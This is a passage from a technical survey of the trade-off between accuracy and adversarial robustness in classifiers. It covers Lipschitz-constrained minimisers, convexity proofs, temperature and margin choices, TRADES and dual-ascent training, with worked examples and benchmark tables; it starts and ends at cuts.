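The multiplier λ is now a single number, because there is one constraint on the average loss instead of one constraint at every input. Theorem 3.1 in Krishnan and colleagues states that a minimiser exists for every p above 1, and that f and λ solve the problem exactly when they meet three conditions:

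- Stationarity: (1/μ)∇·(μ|∇f|^(p−2)∇f) = λg, with no flow across the edge of the input set. As before, μ is the density of the inputs and g(x) is the average derivative of the loss with respect to the prediction at x.
- Feasibility: the average loss is at most t, and λ ≥ 0.
- Complementary slackness: λ·(E[ℓ(f(x), y)] − t) = 0.

In the heat analogy, the material now conducts according to how steep the temperature already is, and λ sets the strength of the heat sources. (The proof that a minimiser exists covers only values of p above the number of input dimensions. This does no harm when p goes to infinity.)

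By Theorem 3.2, the smallest p-norm converges to α*(t) as p grows. For a fixed function, the p-norm rises with p and never exceeds the Lipschitz constant, so the smallest p-norms also rise and stay at or below α*(t). The minimisers change slowly enough from point to point that some sequence of them converges to a function that also meets the loss limit. The Lipschitz constant of this function is at most the limit of the p-norms. It is also at least α*(t), because the function meets the loss limit, so the p-norms must converge to α*(t).

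The data from the clipped-ramp example, with x uniform on [−1, 1] and the sign of x as its label, show the convergence. With squared loss and t = 1/6, the flattest function is the ramp with slope 2. For p = 4, the minimiser on the positive side is

f(x) = 1 − (1 − 1.2x)² up to x = 0.83, and 1 beyond,

with the same shape upside down on the negative side. It satisfies the stationarity condition with λ = 24.9. The derivative of f′(x)³ is −49.8(1 − 1.2x)², and g(x) is −2(1 − 1.2x)².

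| p | Smallest p-norm | Steepest slope of the minimiser |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1.22 | 3.05 |
| 4 | 1.53 | 2.40 |
| 10 | 1.79 | 2.14 |
| 30 | 1.93 | 2.05 |
| limit | 2 | 2 |

At p = 2, the minimiser is 50% steeper than it needs to be, so stopping at a low p gives a function with an unnecessarily high Lipschitz constant.

### Why the loss limit binds

The argument for a trade-off starts from complementary slackness:

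1. Suppose λ = 0. The Lagrangian is then just the average of |∇f|^p divided by p, and its lowest value is zero. Only a constant function reaches it. In terms of heat, an insulated object with no heat sources settles at one temperature throughout.
2. If no constant function meets the loss limit, λ can't be zero, so it is positive.
3. By complementary slackness, the average loss of the minimiser is then exactly t.
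4. Take a tighter limit t₁ and a looser one t₂, both too strict for any constant. The minimiser for t₁ also meets t₂, so the smallest p-norm at t₂ is no higher than at t₁. If the two were equal, the minimiser for t₁ would also be a minimiser for t₂, with a loss below the limit, which contradicts step 3. The tighter limit therefore requires a strictly larger p-norm.

Step 1 requires inputs throughout a connected region. If the data formed two clusters with nothing between them, a function could be constant on each cluster and jump in the gap, and its p-norm would be zero. Krishnan and colleagues exclude this case by assuming that inputs can occur anywhere in a convex set. Even then, if the gap is nearly empty, p must be very large for the p-norm to approach the function's largest slope. If one input in a million falls in the gap and the function has a slope of 1 there and zero elsewhere, its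 p-norm is 0.001 for p = 2 and still only 0.63 for p = 30.

The argument also has a small gap at the end. It gives a strict inequality for each p, but strict inequalities can become equalities in the limit, so it proves only that α*(t) never rises as the allowed loss increases.

### A proof without multipliers

Convexity fills the hole and makes the multipliers unnecessary. Let C be the lowest average loss of any constant function.

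- α*(t) never rises with t, because a looser limit only admits more functions.
- α*(t) is convex. Take the flattest functions f₁ and f₂ for limits t₁ and t₂, and blend them as θf₁ + (1 − θ)f₂ with θ between 0 and 1. The blend's Lipschitz constant is at most θα*(t₁) + (1 − θ)α*(t₂). Since ℓ is convex, its loss is at most θt₁ + (1 − θ)t₂.
- α*(C) = 0, and α*(t) is positive for t below C, because only constant functions have a Lipschitz constant of zero.

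A convex curve that is positive before C and zero at C must fall all the way there. To see this directly, take t₁ < t₂ < C and blend the flattest function for t₁ with the best constant, using θ = (C − t₂)/(C − t₁). The blend meets the limit t₂, so

α*(t₂) ≤ θ·α*(t₁) < α*(t₁).

This proof works for any norm and any finite dataset, and it doesn't need a density, a connected set of inputs or a differential equation. One peer reviewer of the paper by Krishnan and colleagues called the slackness argument "very cute", while another called the inverse relation between loss and Lipschitz constant "somehow trivial". The second reviewer's criticism of the conclusion is reasonable, but the p-norm theorems also provide a way to compute the curve.

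That reviewer also asked how the two optimisation problems are connected. They trace the same curve, with the axes exchanged. For the clipped ramp, the lowest loss is 1/(3α) when α is at least 1 and 1 − α + α²/3 below that. Solving for α gives

α*(t) = 1/(3t) for t up to 1/3,

α*(t) = (3 − √(12t − 3))/2 for t between 1/3 and 1.

| Loss limit t | Smallest Lipschitz constant |
|---|---|
| 0.01 | 33.3 |
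| 0.1 | 3.33 |
| 1/3 | 1 |
| 0.5 | 0.63 |
| 0.75 | 0.28 |
| 1 | 0 |

At α = 2, raising the bound on the Lipschitz constant lowers the loss at a rate of 1/12. At t = 1/6, lowering the limit on the loss raises the smallest Lipschitz constant at the reciprocal rate, 12.

Every function in this table except the last has the right sign at every input other than zero. Across these functions, the Lipschitz constant falls from 33.3 to 0.28 with no additional classification errors. The last function, at t = 1, is zero everywhere, so its output can't be used to distinguish the classes.

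### Accuracy on the chessboard

Krishnan and colleagues saw the same thing in their chessboard experiment. They solved a graph version of the problem, which minimises

(1/p) · [ sum of wᵢⱼ|vᵢ − vⱼ|^p over the links ]

subject to the loss limit. Here vᵢ is the output at vertex i and wᵢⱼ is the weight of a link. They began at p = 2 and used each solution as the starting point for the next p.

The smallest Lipschitz constant fell as the loss margin widened. Test accuracy stayed at 0.93 for every margin below 0.25 and then dropped to 0.54. Confidence fell smoothly over the same range and reached 0.5 at a margin of 0.25, where the classifier no longer favored one class over the other.

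The drop occurs near the margin expected from theory. When the loss is half the squared distance between the output and the label, which is (1, 0) or (0, 1), the constant output (½, ½) has a loss of exactly 0.25 on every example. If the best attainable loss is close to zero, a constant function therefore meets the limit on the loss once the margin reaches about 0.25, and the smallest Lipschitz constant falls to zero.

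On MNIST, accuracy fell along with confidence as the margin grew. The theorems concern only the loss, so they neither predict this drop in accuracy nor rule it out. A limit on the average loss allows the flattest function to misclassify some inputs, such as those close to another class, if its loss on the others is low enough. A reviewer of the paper by Krishnan and colleagues had objected to an earlier version of the MNIST experiment because the Lipschitz constant fell by only 0.1 even at very large margins.

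The units of the chessboard curve are doubtful, because the graph problem uses differences between the values at linked vertices without dividing them by the distance between the vertices. If the weights stay fixed as p grows, the limit is the largest difference across any link, which isn't proportional to the largest slope unless all links have the same length. That may be why the constants in the plot go no higher than about 0.8. In a square with sides of length 1, confident predictions that alternate between neighbouring cells need much steeper slopes. The trade-off still holds, because the convexity proof also applies to the largest difference.

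### Earlier limits from the same group

Two of the three authors had already published related results. In one, *A Fundamental Performance Limitation for Adversarial Classification* (2019), Al Makdah, Katewa and Pasqualetti consider classifiers that take a single number as input and divide the line into intervals. They define sensitivity as the largest rate at which accuracy changes with any parameter of the data distribution, such as a class mean. Under two technical assumptions, they prove that slightly shifting the boundaries from their most accurate positions can lower the sensitivity. Because accuracy starts at its maximum, the shift can't raise it and usually lowers it, but a small enough shift reduces it very little.

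The theorem assumes, among other things, that accuracy is more sensitive to one parameter than to any other. This assumption fails for two equally common classes that follow bell curves with means −1 and 1 and the same spread. At the best threshold, zero, accuracy is equally sensitive to both means, and moving the threshold in either direction makes accuracy more sensitive to one of them. The theorem therefore does not apply to this case, in which Dobriban and colleagues found no trade-off under a different definition of robustness.

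The other result concerns a vehicle that estimates its position from a camera. *Accuracy Prevents Robustness in Perception-based Control* (Al Makdah, Katewa and Pasqualetti, 2019) limits the mean squared error of the estimate and minimises its sensitivity to the amount of noise in the camera's measurements. The same slackness argument applies. If the multiplier on the error limit is zero, the best filter ignores the camera, so if meeting the limit requires the camera, the error must equal the limit.

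A one-step version shows the trade-off. A sensor measures a quantity of variance 1 and adds noise of variance R, and the filter estimates the quantity by multiplying the reading by K. The mean squared error is (1 − K)² + K²R, so its sensitivity to R is K².

| Filter | Error at R = 1 | Error at R = 4 |
|---|---|---|
| K = 0.5, the most accurate at R = 1 | 0.50 | 1.25 |
| K = 0.2 | 0.68 | 0.80 |

Al Makdah and colleagues point out that their measure averages over the random perturbations that noise can produce, whereas an adversary picks the worst one. Still, the trade-off is real for the designer of a filter, who wants a low squared error. For the designer of a classifier, squared error is only a surrogate for the number of mistakes.

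### A trade-off on perfectly separated classes

The trade-off in loss requires only that a constant prediction has a loss above the limit, which is almost always true when the limit is low enough for a useful classifier. So the trade-off appears even when the classes are perfectly separated.

Suppose half of all inputs are at −1 with label −1 and the other half are at 1 with label 1. If the Lipschitz constant is at most α, the scores at the two inputs can differ by at most 2α. The best scores are therefore −α and α, except that for squared loss they are −1 and 1 once α exceeds 1.

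| Lipschitz bound α | Lowest squared loss | Lowest cross-entropy |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.81 | 0.644 |
| 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.474 |
| 1 | 0 | 0.313 |
| 5 | 0 | 0.007 |

The function f(x) = αx attains every loss in the table, except that squared loss needs only f(x) = x in the last row. All these functions have zero standard error and a certified radius of 1 at both inputs, so their robust error is zero for any budget below 1. No classifier that gets both inputs right can do better, because the inputs are only 2 apart. The loss and the Lipschitz constant trade off down every column, while accuracy and robustness are perfect in every row. (This example has no density, so it falls outside the assumptions of Krishnan and colleagues, but the convexity proof covers it.)

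The same holds for any two classes at least 2r apart. The classifier from Yang and colleagues' separation theorem, with its scores clipped between −1 and 1, has zero squared loss and a Lipschitz constant of at most 1/r. It is at the steepest end of the trade-off curve, and it already has a certified radius of r at every input. A reviewer of Krishnan and colleagues' paper complained about the chessboard, where no finite constant brings the loss to zero, and wrote that a more typical dataset would have a perfect classifier with a finite constant.

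### What the lower bound depends on

According to Krishnan and colleagues, the loss function and the data distribution alone set a "fundamental lower bound" on how sensitive a model with a given loss is to an adversary's changes. They search over all functions, so α*(t) is a lower limit for every model with an average loss of t. Unlike Bubeck and Sellke's bound, α*(t) doesn't depend on the number of parameters.

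The smallest Lipschitz constant depends heavily on the loss function. On the two separated points, squared loss never requires a constant above 1, while cross-entropy requires 4.6 for a loss of 0.01, 9.2 for a loss of 0.0001, and more without limit as the allowed loss shrinks. The constant also depends on the numbers used for the labels. On the clipped-ramp data, a squared loss of 0.05 requires a constant of 6.7 if the labels are −1 and 1, but only 0.83 if they are 0 and 1, even though the data and the best possible error rates are the same.

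The step from a large Lipschitz constant to high sensitivity is also unjustified, because the constant gives only an upper limit on how much an attack can raise the loss. A reviewer of Krishnan and colleagues' paper gave the example of adding 0.1·sin(1000x) to the score of a robust classifier. The added term changes the score by at most 0.1, so it can't alter the label where the original score is larger than that, but it has a slope of up to 100.

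In their reply, the authors defended the Lipschitz constant as a measure of the places where the model is most sensitive. The reviewer answered that those places may lie well inside a region with a single label, and that steepness probably matters only near the decision boundary.

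## Why a trade-off in loss need not be one in accuracy

Rescaling a score changes its Lipschitz constant and the loss, but not any label or certified radius. For example, if we divide the score by 10, a correct answer's score might drop from 3 to 0.3, which raises its cross-entropy from 0.05 to 0.55. The same perturbations still fool the classifier, so its standard error and robust error stay the same at every perturbation budget.

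A designer can reach the same combinations of standard and robust error under every positive Lipschitz bound α, because any score can be scaled down to meet the bound without changing either error. The lowest loss J(α) does depend on α, as the complementary-slackness argument shows, so a falling J(α) can't by itself be evidence of a trade-off between the errors.

Rescaling can be applied to nearly all networks in use. According to *Lipschitz Thinking*, every feed-forward network built from standard layers other than attention has a finite Lipschitz constant. The attention layer's slope grows without limit as its inputs grow, but pixel values are bounded, so image networks with attention normally have a finite constant too.

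### Any boundary at any slope

Béthune and colleagues argue that networks with a small Lipschitz constant need not be less accurate. They prove that a function with Lipschitz constant 1 can reproduce any two-class classifier if the regions for the two answers are closed sets. On bounded data, this condition means that the regions are some positive distance apart. If the classes themselves are separated, a network with Lipschitz constant 1 can therefore have a standard error of zero. If they overlap, such networks can still come arbitrarily close to the Bayes classifier.

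The proof uses the signed distance function. Its absolute value at x is the distance from x to the decision boundary, and its sign gives the class the classifier predicts. Moving x by some length changes its distance to the boundary by at most that length, so the function's Lipschitz constant is 1.

For most scores, the certified radius underestimates the distance to the boundary. Here the two are equal, so no other score with the same boundary has larger certificates. Béthune and colleagues point out that an attacker can then succeed in a single step by moving x straight down the slope for a distance of |f(x)|. If the boundary is that of the Bayes classifier, the function has the lowest possible standard error and an exact certificate at every input. Nobody can construct this function for real data because the Bayes boundary is unknown.

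Béthune and colleagues tested how complicated a boundary such networks can learn by training one to reproduce the signed distance to a Koch snowflake, an outline with smaller and smaller spikes. They also replaced all the labels in CIFAR-100 with random ones, and a small network with a Lipschitz constant of about 1 learned these labels with 99.96% accuracy.

That figure is for the training images. On new images the accuracy was 1%, the same as guessing among 100 classes. The experiment shows that a network with a Lipschitz bound of 1 is still flexible enough to memorise a whole dataset, but it provides no evidence about accuracy on new images.

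Certified accuracy in this experiment depended heavily on the loss. The network trained with cross-entropy classified 38% of the training images correctly with a certified ℓ2 radius of at least 36/255, while the network trained with a margin-based loss did so for 91%. Both networks had a Lipschitz constant of about 1 and a training accuracy of at least 99.8%.

Béthune and colleagues think Lipschitz-bounded networks have a poor reputation because of cross-entropy. This loss can't reach zero under a Lipschitz bound, so the networks look as if they can't fit the data. An ordinary network can keep lowering its loss by growing steeper. When they trained one on MNIST, the largest spectral norm of its layers (the most a layer's weights can stretch an input) grew fivefold over 25 passes through the data, while accuracy on new images stayed at about 99%.

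### A loss that gives up the minority

The loss can still reduce accuracy, because it determines which of the available classifiers training selects. Suppose 10% of inputs are at 0 with label −1, and the rest are split equally between −r and r with label +1.

Let a be the score at 0 and b the score at r and −r. (The two outer scores may as well be equal, since averaging f(x) with f(−x) never raises a convex loss here.) The squared loss is

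0.1(a + 1)² + 0.9(b − 1)²,

and the Lipschitz bound requires b − a ≤ αr. When αr is below 2, the minimum is at

a = 0.8 − 0.9αr and b = 0.8 + 0.1αr.

| αr | Score at 0 | Score at ±r | Squared loss | Standard error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.80 | 0.80 | 0.360 | 10% |
| 0.5 | 0.35 | 0.85 | 0.203 | 10% |
| 1 | −0.10 | 0.90 | 0.090 | 0% |
| 2 | −1.00 | 1.00 | 0.000 | 0% |

The score at 0 becomes negative only when αr exceeds 0.8/0.9, or about 0.889. Below that, the best function misclassifies the entire negative minority. The bound keeps the two scores close together, and minimizing the loss puts both near +1 because the positives outnumber the negatives nine to one.

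The same thing happens when the designer limits the loss and minimises the Lipschitz constant. For any loss limit t of 0.111 or more, the flattest function misclassifies every negative input. The clipped ramp and the chessboard kept their accuracy until the output was almost constant, but with unequal classes accuracy can fall much earlier.

Changing the loss removes the problem. The hinge loss with margin m is

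max(0, m − y·f(x)),

which is zero once the correct answer has a score of at least m. With m = αr/2, the function f(x) = α(|x| − r/2) has zero loss and classifies every input correctly, however small α is. Even the trade-off between loss and slope is gone, since the lowest loss is zero at every positive α.

The hinge-loss function can also be more robust than the squared-loss function, even though both have the same Lipschitz constant. For example, with αr = 0.5 and a budget of ε = 0.4r, the squared-loss function is positive everywhere, so its standard and robust errors are both 10%. The hinge-loss function has a certified radius of r/2 at every input, so both its errors are zero.

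As in the earlier example with two separated inputs, the errors that the data allow depend only on the budget ε, not on α or the loss. Here both errors can be zero for ε below r/2, and the data force a choice between them only from ε = r, when the adversary can move an input all the way from one class to the other. Yet a classifier trained with squared loss can misclassify the minority even at a budget of zero.

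### The largest average certificate

Béthune and colleagues also look for the most robust classifier, as opposed to the most accurate one. For a function f with Lipschitz constant 1, the certified radius at x is |f(x)|. They count this radius as positive when the answer is right and negative when it is wrong, which gives y·f(x) for a label y of ±1. They then average this within each class and add the two averages to get what they call mean certifiable robustness.

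The highest possible value is the Wasserstein distance between the classes. If we think of each class as a pile of sand, this is the smallest average distance we must move the sand to turn one pile into the other. The function that reaches this value is called the Wasserstein classifier. Béthune and colleagues prove that its standard error can be arbitrarily close to 50% even when the classes don't overlap.

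An example with inputs on a line shows why. There are 100 negative inputs, at 0, 4, 8 and so on, each paired with a positive input 3 to its right. The score can rise by at most 3 within a pair, so the highest mean certifiable robustness is 3, which the function f(x) = x reaches. Any other function that reaches it must also rise by exactly 3 within every pair. Neighboring pairs are only 1 apart, so the score can fall by at most 1 between them. The scores therefore rise by at least 2 from each pair to the next.

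Adding a constant to the score doesn't change mean certifiable robustness, so we can put the threshold wherever accuracy is highest. But a threshold can separate the negative from the positive in at most two pairs. In every other pair, both inputs are on the same side, so one is misclassified. At most 102 of the 200 inputs are classified correctly, an accuracy of 51%.

A function that changes sign halfway between neighbouring inputs classifies all 200 correctly, with a certified radius of at least ½ at each. Its mean certifiable robustness is only about 1, but its robust error is zero for any budget below ½, compared with at least 49% for the Wasserstein classifier. The loss of accuracy in this example comes from the choice of measure. A few very large certificates can outweigh many mistakes in the average, so the "most robust" classifier by this measure can have a very high robust error.

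### Temperature and margin as controls

Designers can move between these extremes by changing the scale of the loss. Béthune and colleagues multiply the score by a temperature τ before computing the cross-entropy:

log(1 + e^(−τ·y·f(x))).

Training with a Lipschitz bound of 1 and temperature τ is equivalent to training with a bound of τ and no temperature. When τ is very small, the loss is approximately

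log 2 − τ·y·f(x)/2,

so with equally common classes, minimising it amounts to maximising mean certifiable robustness. When τ is large, correct answers with even modest scores have almost no loss, and training concentrates on the remaining mistakes.

In the three-point example, cross-entropy misclassifies the minority unless ταr exceeds ln 17, about 2.83. With αr = 0.5, it does so at a temperature of 1 but not at 6. Béthune and colleagues show the same effect on a mixture of bell curves, where a classifier trained at a low temperature misclassified a small cluster containing a tenth of its class.

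The table gives some of their CIFAR-10 results for networks with Lipschitz constant 1. Budgets are measured in the ℓ2 norm, and the attack is gradient-based.

| Temperature τ | Standard accuracy | Certified, 36/255 | Under attack, 36/255 | Certified, 108/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 40.6% | 37.0% | 39.5% | 29.7% |
| 1 | 51.0% | 43.3% | 48.2% | 29.3% |
| 2 | 56.8% | 44.6% | 53.5% | 23.1% |
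| 4 | 62.1% | 42.9% | 56.8% | 13.1% |
| 8 | 62.8% | 30.8% | 52.5% | 2.0% |

At the smaller budget, standard and certified accuracy rise together up to τ = 2, so there is no trade-off in that range. From τ = 2 to τ = 8, certified accuracy falls by 14 points, but accuracy under attack falls by only one point. Most of the drop in certified accuracy therefore seems to come from the certificates, which become looser at high temperatures. At the larger budget, accuracy under attack also falls, from 45.7% to 38.8%, so part of the trade-off there is probably real.

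Similarly, a larger margin in a hinge loss favours larger certificates. Béthune and colleagues also use a loss that adds a weighted hinge term to −y·f(x). When the weight is zero, this loss gives the Wasserstein classifier, and when it is very large, the loss behaves like the hinge loss alone.

With a well-chosen temperature or margin, a small network with basic data augmentation reached a standard accuracy of 88.2% on CIFAR-10, which Béthune and colleagues call competitive. This is more than six points below the ordinary network on RobustBench, but that network is far larger and uses techniques that they left out.

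*Lipschitz Thinking* describes a margin tied to the budget. For two classes, the margin is m = αε, so the hinge loss is zero exactly when the classifier is right with a certified radius of at least ε. Doubling α doubles both the margin and the best score, which leaves the classifier unchanged. With this loss, the choice of α does not affect accuracy or robustness as long as training finds the minimum.

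### When the bound does matter

Defenders of the Lipschitz argument can reply that designers rarely use this freedom. Designers usually choose one loss and keep it, and they often read the outputs as probabilities, which gives the score's scale a meaning. Then training with a different α selects a different classifier.

Chiron, Mamalet and colleagues (2026) provide good evidence for this reply in *LiST*. They trained networks on CIFAR-10 with the same loss and different Lipschitz bounds, and measured calibration, which is how closely a network's confidence matches its accuracy. For example, a calibrated network is right on 80% of the images for which its confidence is 80%. The certified accuracies below are for an ℓ2 budget of 36/255, and the attack is AutoAttack with a larger ℓ2 budget of 0.5.

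| Lipschitz bound α | Standard accuracy | Certified accuracy | Accuracy under attack | Confidence minus accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 63.1% | 55.9% | 47.5% | −23.0 points |
| 4 | 78.2% | 62.1% | 51.8% | −13.5 points |
| 16 | 85.5% | 47.2% | 46.1% | −3.2 points |
| 32 | 86.7% | 30.8% | 41.9% | +1.5 points |
| 128 | 88.6% | 0.8% | 32.8% | +5.5 points |

As the bound increased from 4 to 128, standard accuracy rose by 10 points and accuracy under attack fell by 19. This is a real trade-off among these trained networks, and a designer who keeps this loss has to accept it. However, a bound of 1 was worse than a bound of 4 on every measure.

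A low bound also makes the network underconfident. At α = 1, its average confidence was about 40%, but 63% of its answers were right. Chiron and colleagues explain that the probability of a label can change sharply between neighbouring regions, and a function with a limited slope has to smooth out the change.

Underconfidence is easy to correct after training, usually by temperature scaling, which divides all the scores by a constant T chosen on held-out images. (If the temperature is instead defined as a multiplier of the scores, it is the reciprocal of this T.) Chiron and colleagues point out that temperature scaling, like any rescaling, leaves every certified radius the same. For the network with α = 1, the best correction was to multiply the scores by about 1.85. The network still misclassified 37% of the images, because rescaling the scores of a trained network can't change its labels.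 Changing the scale before training can change them, because training then produces a different function.

Their own method uses this difference. After each pass through the training data, it finds the best T on held-out images, divides the Lipschitz bound by T and continues training. The bound therefore tightens when the network is overconfident and loosens when it is underconfident. On CIFAR-10, the bound always settled close to 35 from starting values between 0.01 and 10. The resulting network had a standard accuracy of 86.6% and a certified accuracy of 34.5%, and its confidence was off by less than one percentage point on average.

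Chiron and colleagues call this a principled balance between accuracy and robustness, but a network can also be calibrated at other points on the trade-off curve. When they subtracted a fixed amount from the correct class's score during training, which forces the network to score that class higher than the others by a larger margin, they got a standard accuracy of 76.9% and a certified accuracy of 63.1% with nearly the same calibration. Calibration therefore doesn't determine how much accuracy to give up for robustness. The calibrated bound also fell from about 35 with 50,000 training images to about 5 with 1,000, so it isn't a fixed property of the data distribution.

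### Certified accuracy in 2025 and 2026

Networks with a Lipschitz constant of 1 have become considerably more accurate. The table compares BRONet, from 2025, with the largest networks in *LipNeXt*, from January 2026. Each cell gives standard accuracy followed by certified accuracy at an ℓ2 budget of 36/255.

| Training data | BRONet | LipNeXt |
|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 81.6% / 70.6% | 85.0% / 73.2% |
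| CIFAR-10 and generated images | 87.2% / 78.3% | 92.7% / 81.7% |
| CIFAR-100 | 54.3% / 40.2% | 57.4% / 44.1% |
| CIFAR-100 and generated images | 61.6% / 49.1% | 63.6% / 55.2% |
| ImageNet | 49.3% / 37.6% | 57.0% / 41.2% |

When trained with generated images, LipNeXt has a standard accuracy on CIFAR-10 only about two points below RobustBench's ordinary network. This is the best evidence so far that a small Lipschitz constant is compatible with high accuracy on new images. On ImageNet, the gap to ordinary networks remains large. LipNeXt's lead there is also smaller when it is compared with BRONet trained with generated images, which reaches a certified accuracy of 40.7%, half a point below LipNeXt trained without them.

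The budget of 36/255 (about 0.14) is also small. At three times that budget, the 92.7% network has a certified accuracy of 55.8%. Without generated images, enlarging LipNeXt from 64 million to 256 million parameters raised its standard accuracy on CIFAR-10 from 81.5% to 85.0% but lowered its certified accuracy at the larger budget from 45.9% to 43.3%. An older network with a standard accuracy of 71.6% has a higher certified accuracy at that budget than both of these LipNeXt models, at 49.0%.

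The ImageNet results most clearly separate the effect of the Lipschitz constant from that of the training target. The LipNeXt paper reports two versions of its two-billion-parameter network. The version trained for a budget of 36/255 has a standard accuracy of 57.0%, while the version trained for a budget of 1 has a standard accuracy of 41.0% and a certified accuracy of 22.4% at that budget. Both have a Lipschitz constant of at most 1, so the constant can't explain the 16-point difference in standard accuracy. Training for larger certificates lowered accuracy here, but the data may not require a drop that large.

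## Multipliers as the price of robustness in training

In the Lipschitz problems, a multiplier shows how fast the lowest loss changes with the permitted slope. A designer who cares about mistakes can constrain the robust error itself:

minimise S(f) over all classifiers f with R(f) ≤ r,

where r is a cap on robust error. The multiplier λ is then an exchange rate between two kinds of mistake. If λ is zero, the cap costs nothing, so robustness at that level is free. If λ is positive, lowering the cap by a small amount raises the lowest standard error by about λ times that amount.

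### Cheap first gains and expensive last ones

For the two unequal bell curves with a budget of 0.5, no classifier beats the thresholds between 0.693 and 1.386. The exchange rate at a threshold c is therefore the ratio of the slopes of the two errors:

λ = −S′(c)/R′(c) = [0.2φ(c − 1) − 0.8φ(c + 1)] / [0.8φ(c + 0.5) − 0.2φ(c − 0.5)],

where φ is the standard normal density.

| Threshold c | Standard error | Robust error | Multiplier λ |
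|---|---|---|---|
| 0.693 | 11.2% | 20.8% | 0 |
| 0.8 | 11.3% | 20.1% | 0.25 |
| 1 | 11.8% | 19.2% | 1.10 |
| 1.2 | 12.7% | 18.7% | 3.9 |
| 1.3 | 13.2% | 18.6% | 10.3 |
| 1.386 | 13.7% | 18.6% | none |

At a threshold of 1, removing another 0.1 points of robust error adds about 0.11 points of standard error. At 1.3, the same reduction would add more than one point if the rate stayed constant, and the rate is still rising.

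The multipliers at both ends of the table follow from the optimality conditions. If the cap is above 20.8%, the Bayes classifier's robust error is strictly below it, so λ is zero by complementary slackness. If the cap equals the lowest possible robust error, no classifier has a robust error strictly below it, so Slater's condition fails and no finite multiplier exists. When the two classes are equally common, λ is zero at every cap above the lowest possible robust error, because the same threshold minimises both errors.

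### TRADES: choosing the weight in advance

Most designers choose a weight on robustness and accept whatever robust error results. The best-known example is TRADES, the training objective of Zhang and colleagues:

minimise over θ the average of [ cross-entropy at x + β · max over ‖δ‖ ≤ ε of KL(f(x), f(x + δ)) ].

KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how much the network's class probabilities change between x and x + δ. The weight β stays fixed throughout training. (The original paper writes it as 1/λ.)

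The objective comes from splitting robust error into standard error and boundary error. Cross-entropy stands in for the standard error. With two classes, f(x)·f(x + δ) is zero or negative whenever the adversary changes the answer, so Zhang and colleagues bound the boundary error from above by the average of a surrogate of this product that is at least 1 in those cases. They prove that the resulting bound on robust error is nearly exact for some distributions, so nobody can improve it for all distributions at once.

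The attack in each training step starts from x plus small random noise, because the divergence and its gradient are both zero at x. It then takes several steps that increase the divergence before the optimiser updates the network.

In the original experiments on CIFAR-10, a wide 34-layer network trained with β = 1 had a standard accuracy of 88.64% and a robust accuracy of 49.14% under a 20-step gradient attack. Raising β to 6 lowered standard accuracy to 84.92% and raised robust accuracy to 56.61%, though AutoAttack later reduced the latter to 53.08%. The method won a 2018 competition with about 2,000 submissions, and *SORA* (2026) still uses it as a baseline with a weight of 6.

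Zhang and colleagues also varied the weight in experiments with a ResNet-18. The last column below shows the drop in standard accuracy from the previous row divided by the gain in robust accuracy.

| Weight β | Standard accuracy | Robust accuracy | Points lost per point gained |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 91.3% | 26.5% | – |
| 0.2 | 89.6% | 37.7% | 0.16 |
| 1 | 87.0% | 44.7% | 0.37 |
| 2 | 85.2% | 48.2% | 0.51 |
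| 3 | 83.8% | 49.7% | 0.97 |
| 4 | 82.9% | 50.3% | 1.6 |
| 5 | 81.7% | 50.6% | 3.0 |

The standard accuracy lost per point of robust accuracy gained rises along the curve, as it does for the bell curves. The last value is rough because it is based on a gain of only 0.39 points, about as large as the variation between runs. On MNIST with a budget of 0.1, raising β from 0.1 to 5 added 4.6 points of robust accuracy and lowered standard accuracy by only 0.25 points.

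The weight β is not itself the exchange rate between errors. If TRADES used the exact errors, it would minimise

S + βB = (1 − β)S + βR,

so a weight β below 1 would correspond to an exchange rate of β/(1 − β). The rate of 1.10 at threshold 1 needs a weight of about 0.52, and a weight of 1 amounts to minimising robust error alone. With a weight of 6 on the bell curves, the best threshold classifier would always answer −1. Its boundary error is zero, but its robust error of 20% is higher than the attainable 18.6%. In practice, β compares cross-entropy with a divergence, and neither is measured in mistakes, so a weight of 6 can work well.

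### Dual ascent: searching for the multiplier

A designer who knows the required level of robustness but not the multiplier λ that achieves it can use dual ascent to adjust λ during training. The algorithm raises λ when the constraint is violated and lowers it when the constraint is more than satisfied.

For the bell curves with robust error capped at 19.17%, λ starts at 0. The threshold that minimises S + λR is then 0.693, and its robust error exceeds the cap by 1.67 percentage points. With a step size of 40 and errors written as fractions, λ rises to 40 × 0.0167 ≈ 0.67. The best threshold moves to 0.92, where the robust error still exceeds the cap by 0.31 points, so λ rises to 0.79. The next update raises λ to 0.87, and further updates converge to 1.10.

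Robey, Chamon and colleagues (2021), in *Adversarial Robustness with Semi-Infinite Constrained Learning*, apply this idea to neural networks. They minimise the adversarial risk subject to a limit t on the standard risk. The multiplier is therefore the rate at which the lowest adversarial risk falls as t rises, so it measures how much robustness is given up for accuracy. *Algorithms for Adversarially Robust Deep Learning* points out that the same theory applies when the two risks are swapped.

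The problem is "semi-infinite" because of the way they handle the inner attack. They assign each example a number u(x, y) and minimise the average of u subject to

L(θ, x + δ, y) ≤ u(x, y) for every allowed δ.

Each perturbation has its own constraint and multiplier. Raising u by 1 raises the objective by 1, so the multipliers for one example must add up to 1 and form a probability distribution over perturbations. In effect, the adversary chooses a distribution instead of a single attack.

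Robey and colleagues derive a formula for the best distribution. It ignores perturbations whose loss is below some level and weights the others by how far their loss exceeds it. If the loss has a single highest point, a spread-out distribution can only approach the maximum, so the formula is exact only when something limits how concentrated the distribution can be. In the experiments they use a simpler distribution, with weights proportional to the loss, and sample from it approximately by adding noise to gradient steps. The full procedure is:

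1. Start with λ = 0.
2. For each batch of training examples, take several noisy gradient steps to find damaging perturbations.
3. Update the network to lower the loss on the perturbed examples plus λ times the loss on the originals.
4. Compute the standard risk on the training set, subtract t, multiply by a small step size and add the result to λ, stopping at zero.
5. Repeat from step 2.

On CIFAR-10 the noise coefficient was only 0.0001, and robustness got worse above that, so the attack was close to an ordinary gradient attack.

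### What the duality guarantee promises

The guarantee requires a bounded loss that is convex in the prediction and has a Lipschitz constant of at most M. It also makes three assumptions:

- For any blend of two networks' outputs, some network in the family matches it to within ν at every input.
- Some network has a standard risk below t − Mν.
- For every network, the standard and adversarial risks on the training set are within ζ of the true risks, with high probability.

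Robey and colleagues then bound the difference between the lowest constrained adversarial risk and the value of the dual problem on the training set by

Mν + (1 + λ̄)ζ,

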